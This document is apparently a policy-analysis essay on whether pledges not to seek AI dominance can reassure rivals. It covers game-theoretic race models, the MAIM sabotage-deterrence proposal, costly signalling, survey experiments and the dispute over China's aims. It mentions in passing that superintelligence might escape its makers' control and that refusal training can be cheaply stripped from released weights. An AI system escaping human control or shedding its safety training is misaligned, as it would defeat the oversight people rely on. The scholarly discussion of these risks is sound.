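Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found a more disturbing way for cooperation to fail. They suppose that both states want only security but cannot tell exactly how much advantage attack has over defence. If attack has the advantage, they are in a prisoner's dilemma; otherwise they are in an assurance game. Each state estimates the advantage with a small error. A state builds if its estimate clearly favours attack. A state whose estimate slightly favours defence also builds, because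 its rival's estimate may favour attack. The same reasoning then applies to states whose estimates favour defence more strongly, until every state builds. This can happen even when both are certain that they are in the assurance game, provided that being left behind is bad enough compared with building needlessly. The seven-to-one ratio between these two harms in the worked example is more than enough in the simplest versions of their model.

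Acharya and Ramsay also let the states talk first, without penalty. If only one side could speak, talking never made cooperation possible, and under some conditions it failed even when both could. They point out that earlier models gave more hopeful results when the doubt concerned a state's private costs. A pledge about aims addresses doubts about the other government, but not doubts about what the technology will do, and experts still disagree over whether AI favours attackers. No cabinet reasons through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay present the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. Their result is best read as a warning that two peaceful governments may fail to cooperate even after convincing each other of their motives.

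### Models of an AI race

In these games a state either builds or does not, but a race model can also show how carefully it builds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

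A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that believed its rival's pledge not to seek dominance would have less to fear from that rival's success, so its enmity would fall.

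Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely and generally makes it less so. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when the maximum capability is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

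Belief in a pledge could make a race safer without stopping it. Two governments might still appear to be building at full speed but test their systems more thoroughly, because each would fear losing less.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities tends to raise the danger. When every team's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that sees a rival close behind therefore drops most of its precautions, whereas teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. This result doesn't justify keeping promises secret, because the teams in the model know one another's enmity from the start and so need no evidence about motives. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

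The model fits military AI only loosely. It has one prize and one winner, while armed forces adopt hundreds of systems over many years and can copy one another. In the model, a disaster ruins every team equally, but a faulty targeting program mostly harms the people near its targets and the army that relies on it. The model's teams also cannot choose to stay out of the race.

Armed forces also cut corners for reasons other than rivalry. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which a foreign pledge would not have changed.

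More recent models mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. They differ on which game the great powers are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke a war, escape its makers' control or end democracy in the country that builds it, so an informed state would prefer that nobody build it.

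In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, compared with seven in eight in the worked example above. The threshold is this low because mutual cooperation is worth far more than any other outcome.

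Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government might race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington thinks Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it will build. A Chinese promise not to build superintelligence would reverse that decision if it lowered Washington's 20 percent estimate to below 10 percent. A promise about China's aims would reverse it only if it was so convincing that Washington no longer feared a China with superintelligence.

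*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety then loses security if its rival keeps going, so both cut their precautions towards the minimum. This result follows largely from the formula, which leaves out disaster and counts slowing down as a loss of security even for a state that cares nothing about its rival's strength. If leaders think mainly about relative power, as the language of dominance suggests, the model may describe them well. Leaders who also fear a shared catastrophe are closer to Katzke and Futerman's states.

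Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fit both possibilities into one model. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. The researchers find four kinds of world:

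- If the catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other.
- If they fear a rival's victory more than the catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat. Trust decides what happens.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the one behind races to catch up.

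A pledge makes a direct difference only in the third of these worlds. It could also move states from one world to another, because the advantage of winning depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. They think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as fear of losing control spreads. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check how the result follows from the assumptions.

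These models apply to military AI only where a failure would endanger both sides, as it might in nuclear command. Better logistics software poses no shared danger of that kind, so a state has much less reason to prefer that nobody have it.

### Whether superiority needs a disclaimer

Many American officials would reject the search for reassurance because they believe a clear lead in AI would deter war by itself. They think only aggressive countries need to fear American strength, and they consider falling behind intolerable. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Lawfare reports. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling in 2024 for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

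There are good reasons to build military AI despite a rival's pledge. If the rival seeks dominance, building scores −3 in the worked example and not building scores −10. Trust can also be misplaced, as Jervis acknowledged. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for an insecure nationalist with limited grievances, and their attempts to reassure him helped lead to a war that devastated Europe. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself. It may strengthen deterrence, and arming is sometimes sensible even though the rival will arm in response.

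The claim that peaceful countries have nothing to fear is weak. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation not planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that none had, and added the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis used the exchange to show how a government that is sure of its own innocence treats every objection as proof of the objector's guilt. He also argued that a state which makes itself safe by overpowering others still alarms them, because its safety puts it in a position to exploit them. They have little influence over its behaviour if it wouldn't lose much from a breakdown in relations.

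Deterrence also depends on the unspoken promise Schelling described, that a threat won't be carried out if the rival complies, so even a government that relies wholly on superiority has a reason to say how it won't use that superiority.

A lead in AI also takes years to build, so a rival can act before it is complete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for AI dominance would provoke such action. If one state were close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either lose control of the system or use it to gain what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, which would cancel out even nuclear deterrence. They could respond with covert cyberattacks that degrade the model's training and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper argues that this threat would deter any state from making the attempt. It calls the arrangement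 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and contends that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

In this scheme, fear of sabotage restrains states, as trust does in the assurance game. Pledges about aims hardly matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a later paper in which Hendrycks and others say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. But a state would still need to show that its work fell short of a bid for monopoly, or a rival might attack it by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree on a clear ladder of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

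Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if defences improved until covert sabotage no longer worked, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and a state might have to choose between starting a war and accepting its rival's victory.

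The historical record is also thin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself describes a closer parallel, in which the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China get the bomb.

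Researchers disagree about the odds of a preventive attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a team from the research organisation RAND at the low end. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND team thinks the odds depend heavily on leaders' beliefs about how powerful AI will become. A government that boasts that AI will make it dominant may therefore raise the risk even if AI never does.

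Patell and Guest think reassurance could help here, because a rival only needs to trust the United States enough to decide against war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival expects to lose 40 from a preventive war and 100 from American domination, and that the war would certainly prevent the domination. It should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 40 percent likely. An American assurance that lowered its estimate from 50 percent to 30 would therefore prevent the war. The rival would still have strong reason to keep building, since a 30 percent chance of domination is frightening, but the pledge could be well worth making even if it didn't slow the rival's programmes.

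Some who worry about provocation want alternatives to threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the worked example, resilience reduces the loss of 10, so a state can reasonably trust at worse odds.

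The case for superiority is strongest when the lead is modest and the rival would attack if it could. It is weakest when the lead might leave a nuclear power defenceless, which is also when that power would be most tempted to resort to sabotage. Very little of today's military AI comes close to giving a state such a lead. Rivals are unlikely to bomb a data centre over a program that schedules repairs, but a state that announces a "decisive" advantage encourages them to imagine much more powerful systems.

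### Whether this is an arms race

China has promised not to join an AI arms race, and the Pentagon says it is in one. Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace considered annual growth of 4 or 5 percent after inflation normal, and looked for rates above 10 percent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, or roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a single year would have raised its total spending by less than 1 percent.

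Scharre has kept to this view. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at about 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" in which the military that learns to use the technology best will win. Others have reached similar conclusions. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* stresses that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not making weapons. RAND (2026) treats military power as one of five separate races in AI; another is the race to adopt it across the economy.

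Wallace's test is strict. It uses total military spending, so a cheap new technology could transform warfare without showing up. A small share of the budget in one year also doesn't show how quickly that share is growing. Scharre leaves out commercial spending because most of it does not go on weapons, but it produces models that the Pentagon is eager to use. On the looser definition, that states build because others do, Hegseth has some reason to call this an arms race.

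Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma and fears a contest in speed above all. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel compelled to follow, even if the machines decide badly. He compares this with automated stock trading, in which prices can collapse within moments. Regulators can halt trading on an exchange, but no one can halt a war in the same way.

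The definition of "arms race" affects what a rival would learn from China's pledge. If Washington believed that China would avoid an arms race in Wallace's sense, it could expect Chinese military budgets to grow moderately. It would still not know how fast Chinese drones would be allowed to fire or how thoroughly they had been tested.

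## How to judge whether a pledge can be believed

A sincere pledge not to seek dominance can still give a rival no reason to change its plans. Foreign governments cannot observe motives directly, so they have to ask whether an insincere government would have made the same pledge. If it would have done so just as readily, and without giving anything up, economists and political scientists call the pledge cheap talk.

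### How far a pledge should move a rival's estimate

In the worked example, p was the probability that the other state was security-seeking, and a state did better by holding back only if p was at least 0.875. Suppose Washington puts p at 0.6 for Beijing, and Beijing then makes a pledge. Call the chance that a security-seeking government would have made it s, and the chance that a dominance-seeking one would have made it d. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives Washington's new estimate:

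p′ = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)d)

If both kinds of government would certainly have made the pledge, s and d are both 1 and p′ is still 0.6. It is also 0.6 if s and d are both 0.3. A rational rival learns only from the difference between s and d, so warm wording or a senior speaker matters only if insincere governments would find it harder to imitate.

Now suppose Beijing makes a larger sacrifice, one that 80 percent of security-seeking governments would make but only 20 percent of dominance-seeking ones. Washington's estimate becomes 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or 0.857. That is a large rise, but building is still the better choice because the estimate is just below the 0.875 threshold. It would have passed the threshold if only 17 percent of dominance-seeking governments would make the sacrifice, or if Washington had started at 0.65. Two officials whose initial estimates differ slightly can therefore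 see the same act and reasonably give opposite advice.

A second signal of the same strength would raise the estimate to 0.96 if it were independent of the first. It would add nothing if every government that sent the first would also send the second. Chinese leaders have promised for decades not to seek hegemony, and a rival that doubted their earlier promises has little reason to believe another.

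Rivals can also learn from the absence of a signal. If Beijing had not sent the 80/20 signal, Washington's estimate would have dropped to 0.27. The United States says openly that it wants dominance in AI when it could easily have denied it, and a Chinese analyst could count that as evidence of its motives. But American officials may also talk this way to win funding from Congress or frighten enemies, so a security-seeking United States might have said the same.

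Statements of intent that require no sacrifice may still be informative if a government repeats them for long enough. Patell and Guest think that a rival that hears American officials stress the same goals year after year gets noisy but real evidence about what they want. Talks can also prepare for commitments that require more sacrifice, and they let a government find out whether the other side believes it.

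### Costs that an insincere state would not pay

Governments can make their pledges more informative by accepting a loss when they make them or a penalty if they break them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described both methods. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by spending money they will not get back on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by committing so publicly that they will suffer at home if they break their word, a penalty Fearon called an audience cost.

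*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. An installment cost is one the state will pay in the future whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A reducible cost is one the state pays at the start but can later recover by doing what it said. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if it fights, because fewer of its citizens die. The shelters therefore make its threat to fight more believable.

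Fearon and Quek mostly had threats in mind. The kind of cost matters even more for an assurance, which has to show that the sender will not attack. Suppose the rival would hold back if it believed the pledge. In the worked example, a security-seeking state would then hold back too and score 0 instead of −3, a gain of 3. A dominance-seeking state would build alone and score 2 instead of −3, a gain of 5. If states signaled by burning money, the insincere, dominance-seeking state would therefore be willing to burn more.

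Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about a state on course for what they call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way on everything indefinitely. An aggressive state in that position has more to gain than a restrained one from calming its rivals until it has the advantage. It would therefore match any sunk or installment cost that a restrained state would accept, and attack later.

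A useful concession has to hurt a dominance-seeking state more than a peaceful one. With the numbers above, the loss should be more than 5 for the first and less than 3 for the second. Scrapping the ships needed for an invasion comes close to meeting this test, since a country with no plans to invade anyone loses little by giving them up. Political scientists such as Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser have studied this kind of signal, which they call reassurance.

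States rarely make concessions of that size, because a peaceful state also doubts its rival. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the rival will reciprocate, its expected gain falls from 3 to 1.8, and it will refuse any concession that would set it back by more than 1.8. Even this figure assumes it can wait for the rival's response before exposing itself further. As Montgomery argued, steps large enough to prove a benign motive would usually leave a state in danger if its rival turned out to be hostile. Small steps are safe, but they don't prove a benign motive because an aggressor could take them safely too.

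When a state ties its hands, it faces a penalty only if it breaks its pledge. Suppose that penalty would lower any state's payoff by 2.5. A dominance-seeking state that promised restraint and then built alone would score −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by keeping its word. A sincere state would lose nothing. The rival would still not know which kind of state it faced, but it would no longer need to, because both kinds would hold back.

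A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest point out that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Foreign governments usually punish one another by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that had achieved dominance might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead offer a deposit by housing many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and using them remotely. The host would be expected to seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. A sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force, or be so rich by then that losing them would not matter. Patell and Guest present the scheme as speculative, and no government is likely to adopt it soon.

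### Costly signals in AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The first three columns below follow the report, and the last gives a reason to doubt each kind of signal as evidence of non-dominance.

| Signal | When the state pays | Examples in AI | Why a dominance-seeking state might send it |
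|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, commitments to test models | It may expect no serious punishment |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities | Well-tested weapons work better |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for chips in data centres | It can stop cooperating once it is ahead |
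| Reducible costs | At once, with a chance to recover some of it | Models whose workings people can interpret, work on standards, alternative designs | Its own officers want software they understand |

Most of these measures would show that a government is careful with AI, which is valuable in itself, but they would reveal much less about whether it wants to dominate others. An army planning a conquest also has good reason to test its drones thoroughly, because it needs them to hit the right targets. Patell and Guest notice the same problem with research into making models follow their developers' written rules. Developers and governments want obedient models anyway, so funding that research reveals little about their intentions towards other countries.

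CSET also warns that governments can send signals without meaning to. Private companies lead much of AI development, and their interests may differ from those of the country where they are based. Patell and Guest quote a study by Xiao (2025) of Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A laboratory that announces a new model to attract customers may thus alarm a foreign military, regardless of what diplomats say.

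A signal of restraint can cause alarm. The United States could revise its directive on autonomous weapons to show that it will use them cautiously, but Patell and Guest worry that China would take the revision as a hint that the Pentagon had new capabilities to regulate. CSET recommends that governments practise sending and reading such signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors. It also notes that governments have to weigh revealing more about their AI against privacy and security.

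### What makes restraint in AI hard to see

According to Patell and Guest, a rival that wanted to confirm American restraint would have to establish that the advanced AI systems it knew of lacked dangerous abilities, or would refuse to use them against other countries. It would also have to establish that there were no other advanced systems. This second task is harder, because it might require foreigners to track large amounts of computing power across the United States in search of secret data centres.

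Civilian uses of AI make pledges even harder to judge. A model that never controls a weapon could still help scientists invent one, and the finished weapon would not need the model. A government could therefore develop weapons this way without breaking a promise to keep AI out of them. A promise to keep AI out of any research with a military use would prevent this, but few governments would agree to it because it would also rule out much ordinary science.

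Restraint in software is also easy to reverse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply remove that training. An aggressive government gives up almost nothing by sending a signal it could undo within a week, so it would send the signal nearly as often as a peaceful one. Under the updating formula, the rival should therefore learn little from it. A state that scraps a fleet, by contrast, gives its rivals years of warning before it can build another.

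Finally, a government's aims can change. A new leader may want different things, and the same leader may want more as more becomes possible. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Most models of signalling leave it out, because they assume that a state is either peaceful or aggressive and stays that way. Patell and Guest also describe a power shift problem, which is that the way the United States behaves now, when other countries can resist it, may be a poor guide to how it would behave if they could not. Both problems grow as people attach more importance to AI. A leader who says that AI will determine who rules the world gives rivals a reason to discount that leader's present restraint.

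### Why strong states find it harder to reassure

Research on coercion gives another reason to doubt a powerful state's pledge. Schelling argued that every effective threat includes a promise of restraint if the target complies. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so. A strong state is more likely to win a war, so it is more likely to come back with further demands. Its target may therefore decide that it will gain nothing by giving in.

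Cebul and colleagues use this to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Washington would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons, so he had little reason to comply. They also cite the political scientist Todd Sechser, who found that countries resist demands more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before or can project force over long distances. Reid Pauly's 2024 article "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't" takes its title from the target's predicament.

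Their remedy is a reputation for restraint. A state that has kept earlier bargains and has not pressed for more shows that its aims are limited, and it would risk that reputation by cheating. The reputation also doesn't weaken the state's threats. Otto von Bismarck built one for Germany after its victories over Austria and France by taking no Austrian land and signing a series of treaties. This kept Russia and France from allying against him for a time, but his successors undermined that reputation.

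If Cebul and colleagues are right, a promise not to seek dominance becomes less believable as the country making it grows stronger. China's promise was easier to believe when its navy stayed near the coast. A large American lead in military AI would make Washington's threats more convincing, but it would also weaken the credibility of any promise about how Washington would use that lead. The theory does not specify the point at which the harm begins to outweigh the benefit, which Cebul and colleagues say will vary from case to case.

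### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by asking people to judge imaginary crises. In December 2017, Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory. Quek varied the kind of cost that X attached to its threat, and whether that cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. Their average ratings were:

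| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low reducible cost made a signal more convincing than no cost did, but a low cost of the other three kinds did not. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a high installment cost and none could have arisen by chance. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of those who read about a costless threat still found it credible.

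These figures call for some caution because the wording of the experiments evidently mattered a good deal. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable in all four, yet its ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high cost produced in three of them. The experiments also tested threats between unnamed countries, not assurances. If people judge assurances in the same way, small gestures of restraint in AI will mostly fail to convince.

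Cebul and colleagues tested an assurance in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The Chinese leader threatened "active measures" if Washington refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. The researchers varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had later sought further concessions.

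The results supported the theory. When China was stronger, participants found its threats more believable and its assurances less so, and a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. According to *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025), a bad record lowered their credibility by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. That effect is modest, and Takei objects that the bad record combined broken promises with more aggressive behavior.

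Takei's own experiment separated them, and of these studies it comes closest to testing a promise of non-dominance. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half of each group learned that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, which in China's case was its "peaceful rise". All participants then rated how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments. The reminder lowered China's rating by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of participants who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91.

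So even a vague pledge can harm a government that appears to break it. This matters for China's promises on AI, which are so loosely worded that no particular weapon would clearly violate them. Takei's participants read that China had broken a pledge rather than working it out for themselves. Much of the damage may therefore come from a rival government or newspaper making the accusation, which will be more effective against an enemy than a friend. But this reminder did not make participants significantly less willing to work with Beijing. The experiment also did not show whether the original promise had reassured anyone.

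Tying hands works only if the other side notices the penalty for backing down. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that people in a threatened country recognise that a foreign leader would suffer at home for backing down. This lends some support to the mechanism, though the evidence again concerns threats rather than pledges.

None of these experiments concerned military AI, and they measured the opinions of ordinary Americans, not officials. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to respond in the same direction, because they are more used to thinking several moves ahead. But cabinets may be harder to persuade. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer describes an experiment in which groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. Suppose a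 cabinet treated the 80/20 signal as if peaceful states were only twice as likely as aggressive ones to send it, rather than four times as likely. Its estimate would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, still well below the threshold.

Another possible remedy is to ask officials to imagine how their actions look to the rival government. Butterfield thought that leaders' failure to do this was central to the problem. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested this in parallel experiments in China and the United States, and found that the effects depend on what people already believe. Someone who thinks the rival is hostile may imagine that hostility more vividly. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns that using perspective-taking to correct misperception carries risks.

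### The dispute over what China wants

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), published in the journal *International Security*, is the most direct attempt to judge China's assurances. Its computer-assisted analysis covers 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. The sources include *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi*, the Party's policy magazine. The analysis concentrates on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

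Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power that worries more about stability at home than about expansion abroad. They see its aims as clear, limited and mostly older than the People's Republic: secure borders, sovereignty over places such as Taiwan and Tibet, and foreign trade. They found little mention of global leadership or hegemony as a goal. They therefore call a hostile American military posture in the Pacific unwise.

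They were arguing against a view that Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden administration, set out in *The Long Game* (2021). Doshi also relied heavily on Party texts, but concluded that China has a long-term strategy to displace the United States as world leader. He describes three stages. Beijing quietly blunted American power after the Cold War, built its own influence in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended the effort worldwide from about 2016. If Doshi is right, China's moderate language in the first stage was part of the strategy, and an analyst who judged China's aims by counting peaceful phrases from those years would have been misled.

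Critics of Kang and colleagues dispute both their method and their inference. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of letters to the same journal, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object to searching for the words "the United States". Beijing usually attacks Washington through euphemisms that such a search would miss, such as "a certain country" in the 2025 white paper. *Correspondence* also observes that China has taken more risks as its power has grown, even if its goals have stayed the same.

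Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, argues that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues accept that they cannot know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but reply that China teaches these goals to schoolchildren, so they are at least what it wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that this is not the same as what China's leaders believe.

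The newsletter Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* defends the article with a different argument. It points out that analysts often treat China's hawkish statements as true and its peaceful ones as lies, without explaining why. It adds that a message constantly repeated to 1.4 billion people constrains leaders, because they will suffer politically if they visibly contradict it. In Fearon's terms, the Chinese government has tied its hands.

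Pekingnology is right about the double standard, since hawkish statements can be bluffs just as peaceful ones can be deceptions. The argument about constraint is also plausible, and Quek cites research finding that audience costs arise under authoritarian governments as well as democratic ones. But a pledge constrains a government only when the public would see its actions as contradicting the pledge. Chinese schools teach that Taiwan is part of China, so most people taught this would not see a war over the island as hegemony. Beijing also controls the news they would get about the war.

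In Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu argues against inferring China's intentions from what its officials leave unsaid. They do not announce that they intend to bully other governments or carry out cyberattacks, yet both happen. Roy accepts that China's territorial claims have grown only modestly, but says this is because they were already vast. Beijing now pursues them more forcefully, with military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea and growing pressure on Taiwan. Roy thinks the danger for most of China's neighbours is a Chinese veto over their policies, which would not require conquest.

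A reader of Pekingnology argued that few powers have announced that they wanted hegemony before they sought it. They more often spoke of protecting their trade or recovering lost territory, and imperial Japan claimed to be freeing Asia from Western imperialism. The reader suspected that China's official texts would look much the same whether or not China wanted hegemony. If so, s and d in the updating formula would be nearly equal, and Washington would learn little more about Beijing's ultimate aims from thousands of articles than from one.

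Official texts are better evidence on other questions. They show which issues a government ranks highest and where it says it might use force. An opponent who ignored China's warnings about Taiwan, for example, would be reckless. A change in wording can also be informative. If *People's Daily* stopped printing the promise not to seek hegemony, foreign governments would have good reason to worry. Instructions to a government's own officials can be informative too, because an order meant only to mislead foreigners would also mislead the people who have to carry it out. A procurement plan or a training manual for drone units is therefore likely to reveal more about military AI than a white paper written for an international audience.

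### Chinese doubts about American assurances

One of China's most important reasons to distrust American promises dates from 1950. As American forces advanced through Korea that autumn, Washington signalled that it did not intend to attack China. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, argues that Mao Zedong stopped believing such promises once the Americans crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Mao concluded that war was inevitable, and China entered the conflict.

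Roy explains the decision differently, arguing that Mao most feared his new government would not survive the political pressure of having an American ally on its border, even without an invasion. A believable promise not to invade would not have removed that fear. Chinese leaders may have a similar worry about AI today, since an American pledge not to attack would not rule out influence operations or economic pressure.

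In a more recent case, before Muammar al-Gadhafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States joined the military campaign during which he was overthrown and killed. Cebul and colleagues say Washington arguably broke its word. American officials could reply that they acted to protect civilians in an uprising nobody had foreseen, but that would hardly reassure a government that wants to know whether a promise will hold when something unforeseen happens.

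American law gives other countries only limited assurance that a president would keep such a pledge. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Patell and Guest note that presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. In extraordinary circumstances, a president may also tell only eight members of Congress about a covert operation. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these rules so that a president who wanted to exploit a lead in AI would face more resistance at home. They add that a first strike with AI-enabled weapons might involve no American troops and end within a week, and so fall outside some definitions of armed conflict that Congress has considered.

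The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Beijing can compare those promises with the current American policy of seeking a decisive advantage in AI over all adversaries. China's leaders may not find the comparison any less worrying as their country grows more powerful. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in both countries in which a sense of national power made people see greater threats, because they relied more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. Any assurance Washington offered now would also have to outlast President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

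## What happened to earlier pledges of restraint

Five past promises of restraint by great powers left enough evidence to compare what the rival believed with what it then built. They include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which led its signatories to scrap dozens of battleships, and China's pledge, repeated since 1964, not to use nuclear weapons first. Several of the five achieved less than the countries making them had hoped, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with whether the rival believed the promise.

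### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

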